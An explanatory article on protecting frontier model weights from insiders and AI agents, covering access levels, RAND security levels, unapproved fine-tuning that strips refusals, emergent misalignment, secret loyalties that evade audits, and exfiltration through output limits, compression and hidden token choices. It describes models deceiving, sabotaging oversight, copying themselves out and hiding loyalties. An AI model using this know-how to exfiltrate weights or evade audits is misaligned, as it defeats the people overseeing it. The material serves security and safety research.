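# Insider and AI-Agent Access to Frontier Model Weights

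## Model weights and who can reach them

The weights of an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude are numbers stored in a very large file. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model behaves. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable of their time) mostly keep the weights secret, but engineers have to load them to serve customers, and researchers have to load them to study or improve the model. AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line or a job scheduler, now do some of this work. Anyone with enough access could copy the weights out of the company or train the model further into a version that nobody has tested.

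Much of the later writing on the subject builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The report explains that weights are an attractive target because a thief who has them can run the model without paying to train it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Those are old prices for old models, but the same reasoning still applies.

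The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes and are slow to move, which helps the defender somewhat. Research ideas are much harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. Weights are a single object kept in known places, so a company can hope to list everyone who can access them.

### How one model becomes another

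A company saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes what people then do with them. The first and most expensive round of training produces a base checkpoint. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller dataset to suit a particular task or behaviour. This can update all the weights, or it can leave them frozen and train an adapter, a small separate file that changes the model's behaviour when the two load together. An adapter works properly only with the exact checkpoint it was trained on. People can also merge checkpoints by averaging their weights, without further training.

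AI models can now edit weights directly, too. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), three current models edited fifteen released checkpoints, changing less than 1% of the weights in 48 of 87 runs. Scores on a multiple-choice test rose for checkpoints that had started near chance, while strong checkpoints changed little and a few checkpoints got worse. In 30 of the runs, the editing model replaced the original weights with something of its own, usually a hand-made rule, so some of the gain presumably comes from replacing a weak model rather than altering it. These results are decent evidence that an agent with write access can change a model without a training run, but not that it can improve a strong model that way.

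Companies try to keep all such changes inside an approved process, the registered, reviewed and tested route for training, changing and deploying their models. For example, Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, through a 24-hour review before staff could use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the review included checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities. An unsanctioned variant is a version of a model that somebody makes or runs outside the approved process.

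A safety test covers the weights that the testers loaded. Fine-tuning produces different weights, and the original test gives at best indirect evidence about them. Since someone could fine-tune a checkpoint on endless different datasets, no company can test every possible resulting model in advance.

Even approved changes to a model are hard to test adequately. Delaney and colleagues warn that internal models change through short-lived variants and experimental alterations, which can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the company assessed. They propose that companies reassess the risk when a new system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a training method that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out, with quarterly reports as a backstop. That seems sensible for variants the company knows about, but the risk from unknown variants depends heavily on how many people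 and agents can make them.

### Five places where the weights are in use

RAND considered five environments in which a company has to protect weights: training, research, internal deployment, a public API and on-premises deployment.

During training, engineers run the jobs that produce the weights and save the checkpoints. The research environment is for work on existing large models, mainly fine-tuning. Its users are researchers and, increasingly, the agents that run experiments for them. Some of this work doesn't need the weight file itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most demanding level of protection, lists four activities that need the file: training, inference (running the model to get answers), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's inner workings). It proposes keeping these four inside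 isolated enclaves and having AI models run their research experiments elsewhere.

Internal deployment means that a company's own staff use the model for tasks such as code review, security monitoring and research. A broad group of staff has this access, often to models more capable than any on sale. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4 for about six months.

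Through a public API, customers' software sends queries to the model without direct access to its weights. Some customers can also fine-tune the model, but the developer's engineers run the service. In an on-premises deployment, a separate organization runs the model independently on its own machines, so its staff have the most direct access to the weights.

According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common. Even RAND's second security level, which is fairly modest, requires companies to store weights only on servers.

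### Kinds of access, from weakest to strongest

The weakest kind of access is the ability to query a model, which means sending it text and receiving its output without reaching the weights. Every customer and most employees can do this. How much it allows depends on the model. Some insiders can query "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters and are used for purposes such as measuring raw capability. An employee who wanted help with a cyberattack might need only this access. Someone who can make enough queries can also train a new model to imitate the answers, a technique known as distillation, and get a rough substitute for the original.

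The next level of access is fine-tuning through a restricted interface. The user supplies the training material, and the company's software updates the weights without revealing them. Customers who want a specialized model need this access, as do many researchers. It can be enough to produce a model that nobody has tested. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish the weights, notes that fine-tuning can bypass built-in safeguards. A user can do this without seeing the weights, whereas stealing the model takes much stronger access.

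Researchers who debug a model or study its internals usually want to run their own code on the machine that holds the weights. This code can fine-tune the model however they like or edit individual weights. It can also send the weights out, unless something limits how much data can leave the machine.

Some interpretability and debugging work requires reading the weights, which means having the file open to inspection. Many existing workflows have no separate permission for reading because, as RAND observed, popular software for both kinds of work provides full access to the weights. Anyone who can read a file on an ordinary computer can also copy it elsewhere. Allowing reading without copying takes special arrangements, such as a disconnected network in a room where nobody may bring in a storage device.

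Few people have a legitimate reason to copy the full weights. Infrastructure staff do when they set up a new data centre or duplicate a production model. Anyone holding an unauthorized copy outside the company can run the model without restriction or monitoring and fine-tune it as often as they like, and the company cannot recall the copy.

Changing the code that guards the weights belongs at the top of the scale, although it fits a little awkwardly because the security and infrastructure engineers who maintain that code may never work with the weights directly. But someone who can rewrite the permission rules can grant themselves any of the other kinds of access, and if they can also alter the logging, they can hide that they did so. RAND therefore classes both these changes and direct use of the weights as "sensitive interactions".

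Access to a company's ordinary code is less serious than access to its model weights. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), anybody at OpenAI who could access its code could see the technical details of many projects, because most of the code was in one shared repository. OpenAI replied that this repository does not contain the weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories under strict controls. If so, employees with access to the shared repository could have learned a lot about how OpenAI builds models, but that access would not have let them take the weights.

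### Who counts as an insider

Delaney and colleagues use "insider" for employees and contractors with privileged access. The term needs to be broader for model weights, because a partner's administrators may run the model on their own machines, a vendor may hold credentials to the systems around it, and an AI agent may have permission to start a fine-tuning job. Here, an insider is a person or AI agent that has authorized access and could misuse it.

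The definition includes people who mean no harm, and RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to their mistakes. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), insiders begin with legitimate credentials and know the systems, while external attackers have to get past a company's perimeter. An outsider who steals an employee's password is not an insider but gains much of the same access, so RAND expects defences against either to work against both.

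Counting AI agents as insiders is newer, and the term is not yet used consistently. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to guard against insider threats, including models copying themselves to outside systems. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella argues that models need not be malicious to be insider risks, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

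Delaney and colleagues have reason to treat employees and AI models separately. A company judges an employee's motives by background checks and past security violations, but it judges a model's by watching how it behaves in staged opportunities to misbehave, or by examining its internals. Neither set of methods works for the other group, and the threat of prosecution doesn't carry over to models either. But a credential that can copy the weights works for whoever holds it, so using the same word for both seems justified for questions about access, despite these differences.

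### RAND's security levels

RAND also supplied the scale that people in the field use to describe how well a system protects its weights. Each level names the strongest attacker that the system can probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2: most professional but opportunistic attackers, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
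- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by the world's leading state-sponsored hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then collected 38 ways of getting at weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion), including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two insider-threat specialists. Experts rated how feasible each attack was for each group on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers had a realistic chance of carrying out the attack it was meant to stop, and adjusted the results after further rounds of consultation.

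The levels are therefore organized expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but the group behind the draft SL5 standard wants companies to be able to attain it by 2028 or 2029.

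SL2's threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level meant to withstand them. It also covers crime syndicates, because stopping either group takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against employees working for a foreign intelligence service, who are harder to stop than disgruntled ones.

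The scale also grades only protection against theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. It does not cover an insider who fine-tunes a model in place without taking anything, though several SL3 measures would hinder that person. Thiergart and colleagues go further than RAND by making model integrity, meaning protection from tampering, an explicit aim of SL5.

One of those SL3 measures is to give fewer people access. RAND's benchmark allows 100 people to run arbitrary code beside the weights under an output limit, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

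## Fine-tuning a model outside the approved process

RAND's SL3 benchmark would still let 100 people run their own code on the machines that hold the weights. Any of them, or an AI agent using their credentials, could start an unapproved training run. Besides access to the weights, they would need only some computing time and data.

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of requests and answers. A program runs the model on each pair, calculates the probability the model assigns to the answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies use both methods routinely, so an unapproved run needs no unusual tools.

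Fine-tuning produces either a new checkpoint as large as the original or a much smaller adapter. The fine-tuned model could run on the research machines where it was trained or on the servers that already run the company's models. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of adapters by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that one server can keep many adapters in memory beside a single copy of the original weights and run them all at the same time. An unregistered adapter on such a server would be harder to notice because it would need hardly any hardware of its own.

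### How small a change can be

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices (grids of numbers), with several in each layer of the model. The usual kind of adapter, called LoRA, leaves each matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d-by-k matrix, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The person who trains the adapter chooses its rank, r, which is usually small. The adapter has r(d + k) parameters for that matrix, while full fine-tuning would change all d × k parameters of W.

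Suppose someone trains a rank-16 adapter for a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, applying it to four 8192-by-8192 matrices in each layer. (Real matrices vary in size, but this is about the right scale.) The adapter needs 16 × (8192 + 8192) = 262,144 parameters for each matrix, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself. For all 320 matrices, it needs about 84 million. At 16 bits per parameter, the adapter file is 168 MB, while the full model is 140 GB, more than 800 times as large.

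Thinking Machines found that these small adapter files worked as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, provided that they covered all the model's layers. They fell behind only when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning, where each answer yields just a score, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

An adapter can be as small as 26 bytes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers that adjust a model of about 7 billion parameters. They report that its score on a test of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Elsewhere the paper lists the original model at 88% on the same test, so part of that gain may come from how they measured the starting point. But the model's average over six mathematics tests also rose from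 40% to 50%, compared with 55% when training could change every weight. The training presumably brought out skills the model already had, since 26 bytes can store hardly any mathematics.

Adapters also need less hardware. Full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for every weight during training, often at higher precision, so it usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model. An adapter needs those extra numbers only for its own parameters, and Thinking Machines puts its hardware needs only slightly above those of running the model. For each matrix, a full training step does three multiplications that take equal amounts of computation: one to produce the output, one to carry the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how to change the matrix. An adapter needs very little computation for the third, so its total is slightly over two-thirds that of full fine-tuning.

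*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained adapters for a 32-billion-parameter model on a single GB10, a chip for desktop machines, but used eight H100 data-centre chips for full fine-tuning. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody will train one on a desktop. But an insider who can already run a frontier model has most of the hardware they need to fine-tune it.

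Unapproved fine-tuning is a problem for any company that relies mainly on output limits. A cap on outgoing data can make it impractical to copy out a 140 GB model, but an insider can train, store and use a modified version on the company's own machines, and only its answers need to leave. A cap meant for full models might even let the adapter file through, though that file is of little use without the exact checkpoint it belongs to.

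### How little training removes refusals

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can quickly undo this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using rank-16 adapters and at most 100 harmful requests with answers. Before fine-tuning, the models refused 91% to 100% of the requests in a standard set of harmful requests. After training on all 100 examples, they refused at most 6% in any of three runs per model. A separate safety-judging model rated 84% to 98% of their answers unsafe.

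An insider may not need even 100 examples. Microsoft (2026) reports that training on a single, fairly mild prompt weakened the safety behaviour of 15 open models of up to 20 billion parameters. In the largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, safety behaviour weakened in every category of harm tested, including many unrelated to the prompt.

These are small models, and the evidence for large ones is thinner. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers cut the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that was then the strongest with public weights, from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing. This account is secondhand, but the cost is believable because training an adapter takes little computing.

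Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that models fine-tuned on data from a specialist field often refuse far fewer harmful requests. So an employee who skips the approved process just to save time may end up with an unsafe model without knowing it. Microsoft advises teams to run safety tests alongside the usual capability tests whenever they adapt a model, but this advice only reaches people who follow the process.

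Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and Lee and colleagues mention one that lasts through hundreds of training steps. An insider with lasting access to the weights can train for longer than that, so such safeguards seem more likely to hinder unapproved fine-tuning than to prevent it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas the training data doesn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

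How often misalignment appears depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards for their interesting results. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein then ran a much larger replication. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, which took 43 steps with a rank-32 adapter, and another copy on secure code. An AI judge scored how both copies completed 240 neutrally worded sentences. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13 percentage points on this test and by 23 on a test of deception. But only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each have over 200 billion parameters, and larger models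 were generally more susceptible. That correlation is imprecise because it rests on 13 models, but it is a concern for companies whose models are among the largest.

The same study found that models mostly learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. When the researchers stopped training early enough to avoid misalignment, the models kept 93% of the coding skill on average. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. That seems right for the approved process, if somebody checks the model at intervals during training. A person working outside the process may not check, and one who wants a misaligned model has no reason to stop training early.

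Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than bad code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. The model became broadly misaligned in every case, but not when trained on correct answers. After training on bad car advice, for instance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

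More realistic training produced milder results. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, but did not become broadly malicious. Careless employees are therefore less likely to produce a severely misaligned model than the synthetic datasets suggest.

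Other groups have since reported emergent misalignment at substantial rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues also reproduced the effect but found that it is highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Further training appeared to reverse it quickly, but most of that apparent speed disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. This casts some doubt on a reassuring finding by Wang and colleagues, who used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

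It is hard to predict what a given dataset will do to a given model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

### Concealed loyalties

Users would probably notice if a model no longer refused anything or praised world domination, at least if they talked with it for long. A more ambitious insider might want a model that behaves normally with almost everybody while secretly serving one person or group.

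As *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains, people who try to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems take over much of that work, their loyalty starts to matter more than that of the people they replaced. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to favour a particular leader, and armies and ministries would then deploy it themselves, believing it worked for them.

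This argument assumes that institutions will give models a great deal of authority, which depends on politics as much as technology. It also assumes that the loyalty will stay hidden, which researchers can already test. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to encourage users to take extreme actions that would help a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. The models did this in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

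They then audited the models with five techniques that rely only on prompting, such as questioning the model directly. They tried each technique 30 times per model at each of several levels of advance knowledge. Every technique failed every time when the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, and all still failed when the auditor also knew the conditions that triggered the behaviour. Knowing the politician's identity instead of the triggers helped somewhat, but the highest success rate on the three main models was 17%. An automated auditing agent did no better without the politician's name.

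Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial AI model rate how concerning it found 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset. In a dataset where 12.5% of the material was harmful, five of the seven conversations that got the highest rating came from the harmful part. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three that got the highest rating did. Finding one such conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

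These results may overstate or understate the threat. The samples were small, and the loyalties showed up less reliably in settings unlike the training data. Nobody tried to detect the loyalties by examining the models' internals, which a company's own auditors could do and which might work much better. But a well-resourced attacker could probably build a more dependable loyalty than two researchers did, and might also disguise the training data. Building a loyalty would still take more work than removing refusals, since it needed a far larger dataset.

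### Whether release testing would catch a variant

The tests that companies run before releasing a model will probably catch crude changes to it. If a model's refusal rate has fallen from 95% to nearly zero, a standard test will show it at once. Testers would also soon notice a model that gives malicious answers to a quarter of unrelated prompts.

Release testing is a weaker defence against a concealed loyalty. The check that worked best for Lamerton and Roger requires the actual training data, which an insider who altered the model outside the approved process would be unlikely to hand over. An insider could also load an adapter after testing ends. Unapproved changes to live products do happen. In 2025, xAI blamed unauthorized edits for some of the strange behaviour of its chatbot Grok, though those edits changed its instructions, not its weights.

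Release testing has a bigger gap, which is that it applies only to models somebody wants to release. An insider who wants help with a cyberattack can run an altered copy privately and never submit it. They don't need to disguise its behaviour, because nobody else will use it. Better tests would not help, so the company would have to prevent the training run by limiting who can reach the weights and start jobs, or else detect computing use that matches no registered job.

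An insider gains little by fine-tuning a company's model without approval if it is no better than models whose weights anyone can download, since they could fine-tune one of those elsewhere with less risk of discovery. They gain much more if the model is the company's strongest unreleased one, because the altered version could give one person abilities that nobody outside the company has, without the refusals that normally restrict their use.

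### Misaligned models made on purpose

Safety researchers need misaligned models, so a company cannot solve the problem by forbidding its staff to train them. Wang and colleagues made many misaligned versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini, some of them from helpful-only models. By comparing the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, they found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". It was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the altered versions. The pattern sometimes revealed misalignment before ordinary tests did. Researchers could not have found this possible detection method without making misaligned models, just as Lamerton and Roger needed disloyal models to test how well audits work.

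This legitimate work makes misuse harder to spot. Safety teams often have datasets of harmful answers, or models that no longer refuse anything, on their machines, and nobody can tell from the files whether their maker wanted to study the behaviour or use it. It would make more sense to require researchers to register each variant, restrict who can run it and delete it when the experiment ends. An unregistered variant would then break the rules even if it were harmless, and checking whether a variant is registered is much easier than establishing why somebody made it.

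## Copying weights out, and the interfaces and output limits that prevent it

An insider who fine-tunes a model on the company's own machines never has to move a large file. Somebody who wants to keep the model, sell it or run it unobserved does have to, and the size of the file works against them. The time they need is a simple division:

copying time = effective size of the weights ÷ permitted output rate

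Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that a low enough upload limit might keep an attacker from copying the weights out, even if the attacker had completely taken over the servers that run the model. Upload limits are also fairly simple to enforce.

The effective size is the amount of data a thief needs to get a useful model, which can be much less than the size of the file. RAND points out that 4-bit versions of models still perform decently, so if a company stores each weight as a 16-bit number, a thief could take just a quarter of the data. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network work on each token. RAND thinks that even 25% of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would bring the effective size of a 1 TB model down to 62.5 GB.

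RAND expects people to find more savings like these and advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size, and preferably less. Later work supports this advice. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model about 16-fold with little loss on a standard test, and their results suggest that larger models may shrink further.

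### Three ways to use weights without taking them

At SL3, RAND wants all access to the weights to go through an interface that makes copying difficult, even for authorized users. It recommends three such interfaces, and a company can use different ones for different kinds of work.

The most restrictive interface is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. Customers get a function that accepts text and returns only the model's output. For trusted researchers, RAND suggests two functions. One accepts a numerical input and returns the final layer's output. The other accepts an error signal for the final layer and passes it back through the model to the input. RAND thinks this could support reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning without showing anybody the weights. But researchers could not look at the middle layers, edit individual weights or try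 a training method that the functions don't support.

These functions are hard to review. One that returns a single weight may look harmless, but a user could call it again for every weight in the model. RAND also warns against letting users run the model with any loss function they like (the formula that scores a model's errors), since an engineer could easily use this to extract the weights. That restriction would get in the way of researchers, who often want to experiment with loss functions.

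The next option is a capped server. Users upload any code and data they want through one channel and receive results through another that limits how much can leave. This permits nearly any experiment, including interpretability work, as long as the results are small. Test scores and graphs fit easily within the limit, but records of a model's internal activity can quickly exceed it. In a model with 80 layers and 8192 16-bit numbers per layer, the activity for one token takes up 1.3 MB, so a quota of 1 GB a month would run out after about 760 tokens. Researchers would have to analyze these records on the server and take out only their conclusions.

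RAND's last option is an isolated network. Engineers can run any code, read the weights and produce unlimited output, but only on computers with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. This suits the most flexible research, but it rules out remote work, and RAND considers it more expensive and harder to scale. It also relies on people being unable to carry much information out in their heads or on paper. RAND expects that it may become harder to ensure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

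As of RAND's 2024 report, the popular debugging and interpretability software that gives users the full weights satisfied none of these options. A company could presumably still run that software inside a capped server or an isolated room, but researchers would no longer be able to load a model on any available machine, which may be a considerable inconvenience.

### What the limits add up to

RAND gives several example limits for the capped server. Total output might stay below 1% of the model's size per year, or the outgoing channel might carry 400 KB an hour. Approved researchers might each get 1 GB a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. These limits give very different levels of protection. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy a 1 TB model with 16-bit weights if they used the whole allowance to do it. The bottom row is RAND's example for SL4.

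| Output limit | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | Tenfold discount (100 GB) | Quarter of a 4-bit copy (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a month, one account | 250 months | 100 months | 63 months |
| 1 GB a month each, 50 accounts | 5 months | 2 months | about 5 weeks |
| 400 KB an hour in total | 71 years | 29 years | 18 years |
| 1% of stored size a year | 25 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 5% of stored size a year | 5 years | 2 years | 15 months |

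A researcher acting alone would need about 21 years to take a 4-bit copy, and the model would be obsolete by then. But 50 accounts could together copy out 600 GB a year, 60 times the 1% limit. One intruder or AI agent is more likely to get control of many accounts, or of the system that assigns the quotas, than 50 researchers are to conspire. A company should therefore also enforce a limit on the total. To keep 50 accounts within 1% a year, it could give each only about 17 MB a month.

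RAND also mistakenly describes 400 KB an hour as about 100 bits per second. The correct figure is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND probably confused bits with bytes. The limit is still very strict, since it allows only 3.5 GB out a year.

All these times depend on the model being large. Under a fixed limit, a 10 TB model would take ten times as long to copy as a 1 TB model. RAND accepts that output limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

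The experts RAND interviewed debated output limits heatedly. Some considered them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The arithmetic supports the first group on bulk theft by one researcher. How much the limits would harm research depends on how much analysis people can move onto the server, which nobody seems to have measured.

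### Limits in hardware

Some insiders can change the software that enforces an output limit. At SL4, RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce it, for instance through cables that can carry only a limited amount of data. The SL4 limit covers every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world, while the SL3 limit covers only some of the interfaces. RAND gives the example of a total of 5% of the model's size per year, but says that setting the threshold properly needs more research.

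RAND also wants these connections to pass through specialized chips that cannot run arbitrary code. The chips would accept only simple requests to run the model or, if necessary, to train it. Researchers outside the protected area would then lose the freedom that the capped server gave them.

For SL5, RAND suggests that no more than 50 GB of data a month, in any form, should leave a completely isolated network. Oddly, that equals 50 SL3 quotas and, for a 1 TB model, is 12 times the SL4 limit. The cap alone would be a weak barrier. RAND relies more on having several people review every transfer, which should be rare, and on storage devices that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights.

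In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to set a physical limit on outputs based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, rather than a fixed number. The limit should hold even if nobody notices the theft. They acknowledge that this works only when the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that otherwise a company needs other controls. To keep outputs small, they suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before the answers leave, or combining many results into a summary.

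Output limits do not stop an administrator from reading the weights on the server. A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone with full control of the machine can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. In RAND's version, the environment generates the decryption key and never releases it. It runs only signed, previously audited code, which decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the model's response, but cannot send out the weights or the key.

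An administrator could then keep the server running without being able to read the model. The method seems better suited to serving customers than to research, where people change their code many times a day and each change would need an audit.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step. In mid-2024, the technology was not ready for production use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against physical attacks. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still listed as an open question whether chips that meet their hardware security requirements will be available in time.

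### The traffic that has to leave

Researchers can often work with small outputs, but servers that answer customers have to send out all the text those customers request. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 post, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text per day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. An output limit high enough to allow all this text would therefore let a thief copy out the model in roughly a day.

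One reader objected that a thief who used the entire allowance would have to block every answer to customers for 24 hours, which somebody would surely notice. The post's author agreed. A patient thief would have to stay within the spare capacity that a company keeps for busy periods, or hide among the normal traffic. The limit mainly prevents a theft too fast for the security team to react to.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", according to its report *Activating ASL3 protections*. These restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected, so at launch they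 probably did more to help detect theft than to prevent it. Anthropic also found that introducing the limits forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which helped its security team in other ways.

Compressing the answers before they leave allows a tighter limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which the sender and the receiver both have a small language model that predicts each next token. Tokens to which the model assigns a high probability need very few bits. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reduced chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, and versions fine-tuned for particular topics reduced them to 9%. When the large model first rewrote its answers to mathematics and coding problems as briefly as possible, the compressed text was about 3% of the original size.

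If all traffic shrank this much, a company could lower its output limit to match. Copying 1 TB would then take around ten days with the 9% method, or a month with the 3% method. But the thief can also compress the weights, and RAND's tenfold reduction for this would cut those times to about one day and three days.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method. A small model outside the boundary attempts a problem and then asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the boundary. On most of the easier tests, this corrected between 23% and 40% of the answers that the small model had got wrong but the stronger model could get right. But much of the improvement came from the small model reconsidering its work. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it did slightly better when it answered its own questions than when the stronger model answered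 them. The method is interesting, but no company could run a product on it yet.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in its answers to customers by making small changes to the wording. Neither the amount of traffic nor the text would look unusual. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

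Their method relies on how models choose words. For each candidate token i, the model calculates a score lᵢ. In one common procedure, the software divides the score by a temperature setting T, adds a random number gᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest value of lᵢ/T + gᵢ

The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and find out which token the server should have chosen. To hide data in its answers, the server has to send different tokens at least some of the time. The company can therefore log every answer with its seed and have a separate verification server recalculate a random sample.

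Honest servers also deviate occasionally, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In the experiments, this left more than one possible choice for about 2% of tokens. The verification server has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly explain, so a thief can hide data only in the choice among those tokens. If the server would accept n tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ n bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable.

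For a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the capacity that the answers would otherwise offer. A theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days, or about 20 with the tenfold discount. The false positive rate is given as below 1% in their abstract but 0.01% in their introduction, a large difference for a service that produces billions of tokens. Checking takes fairly little compute, because a server can process a finished answer in one pass and needs to check only a sample.

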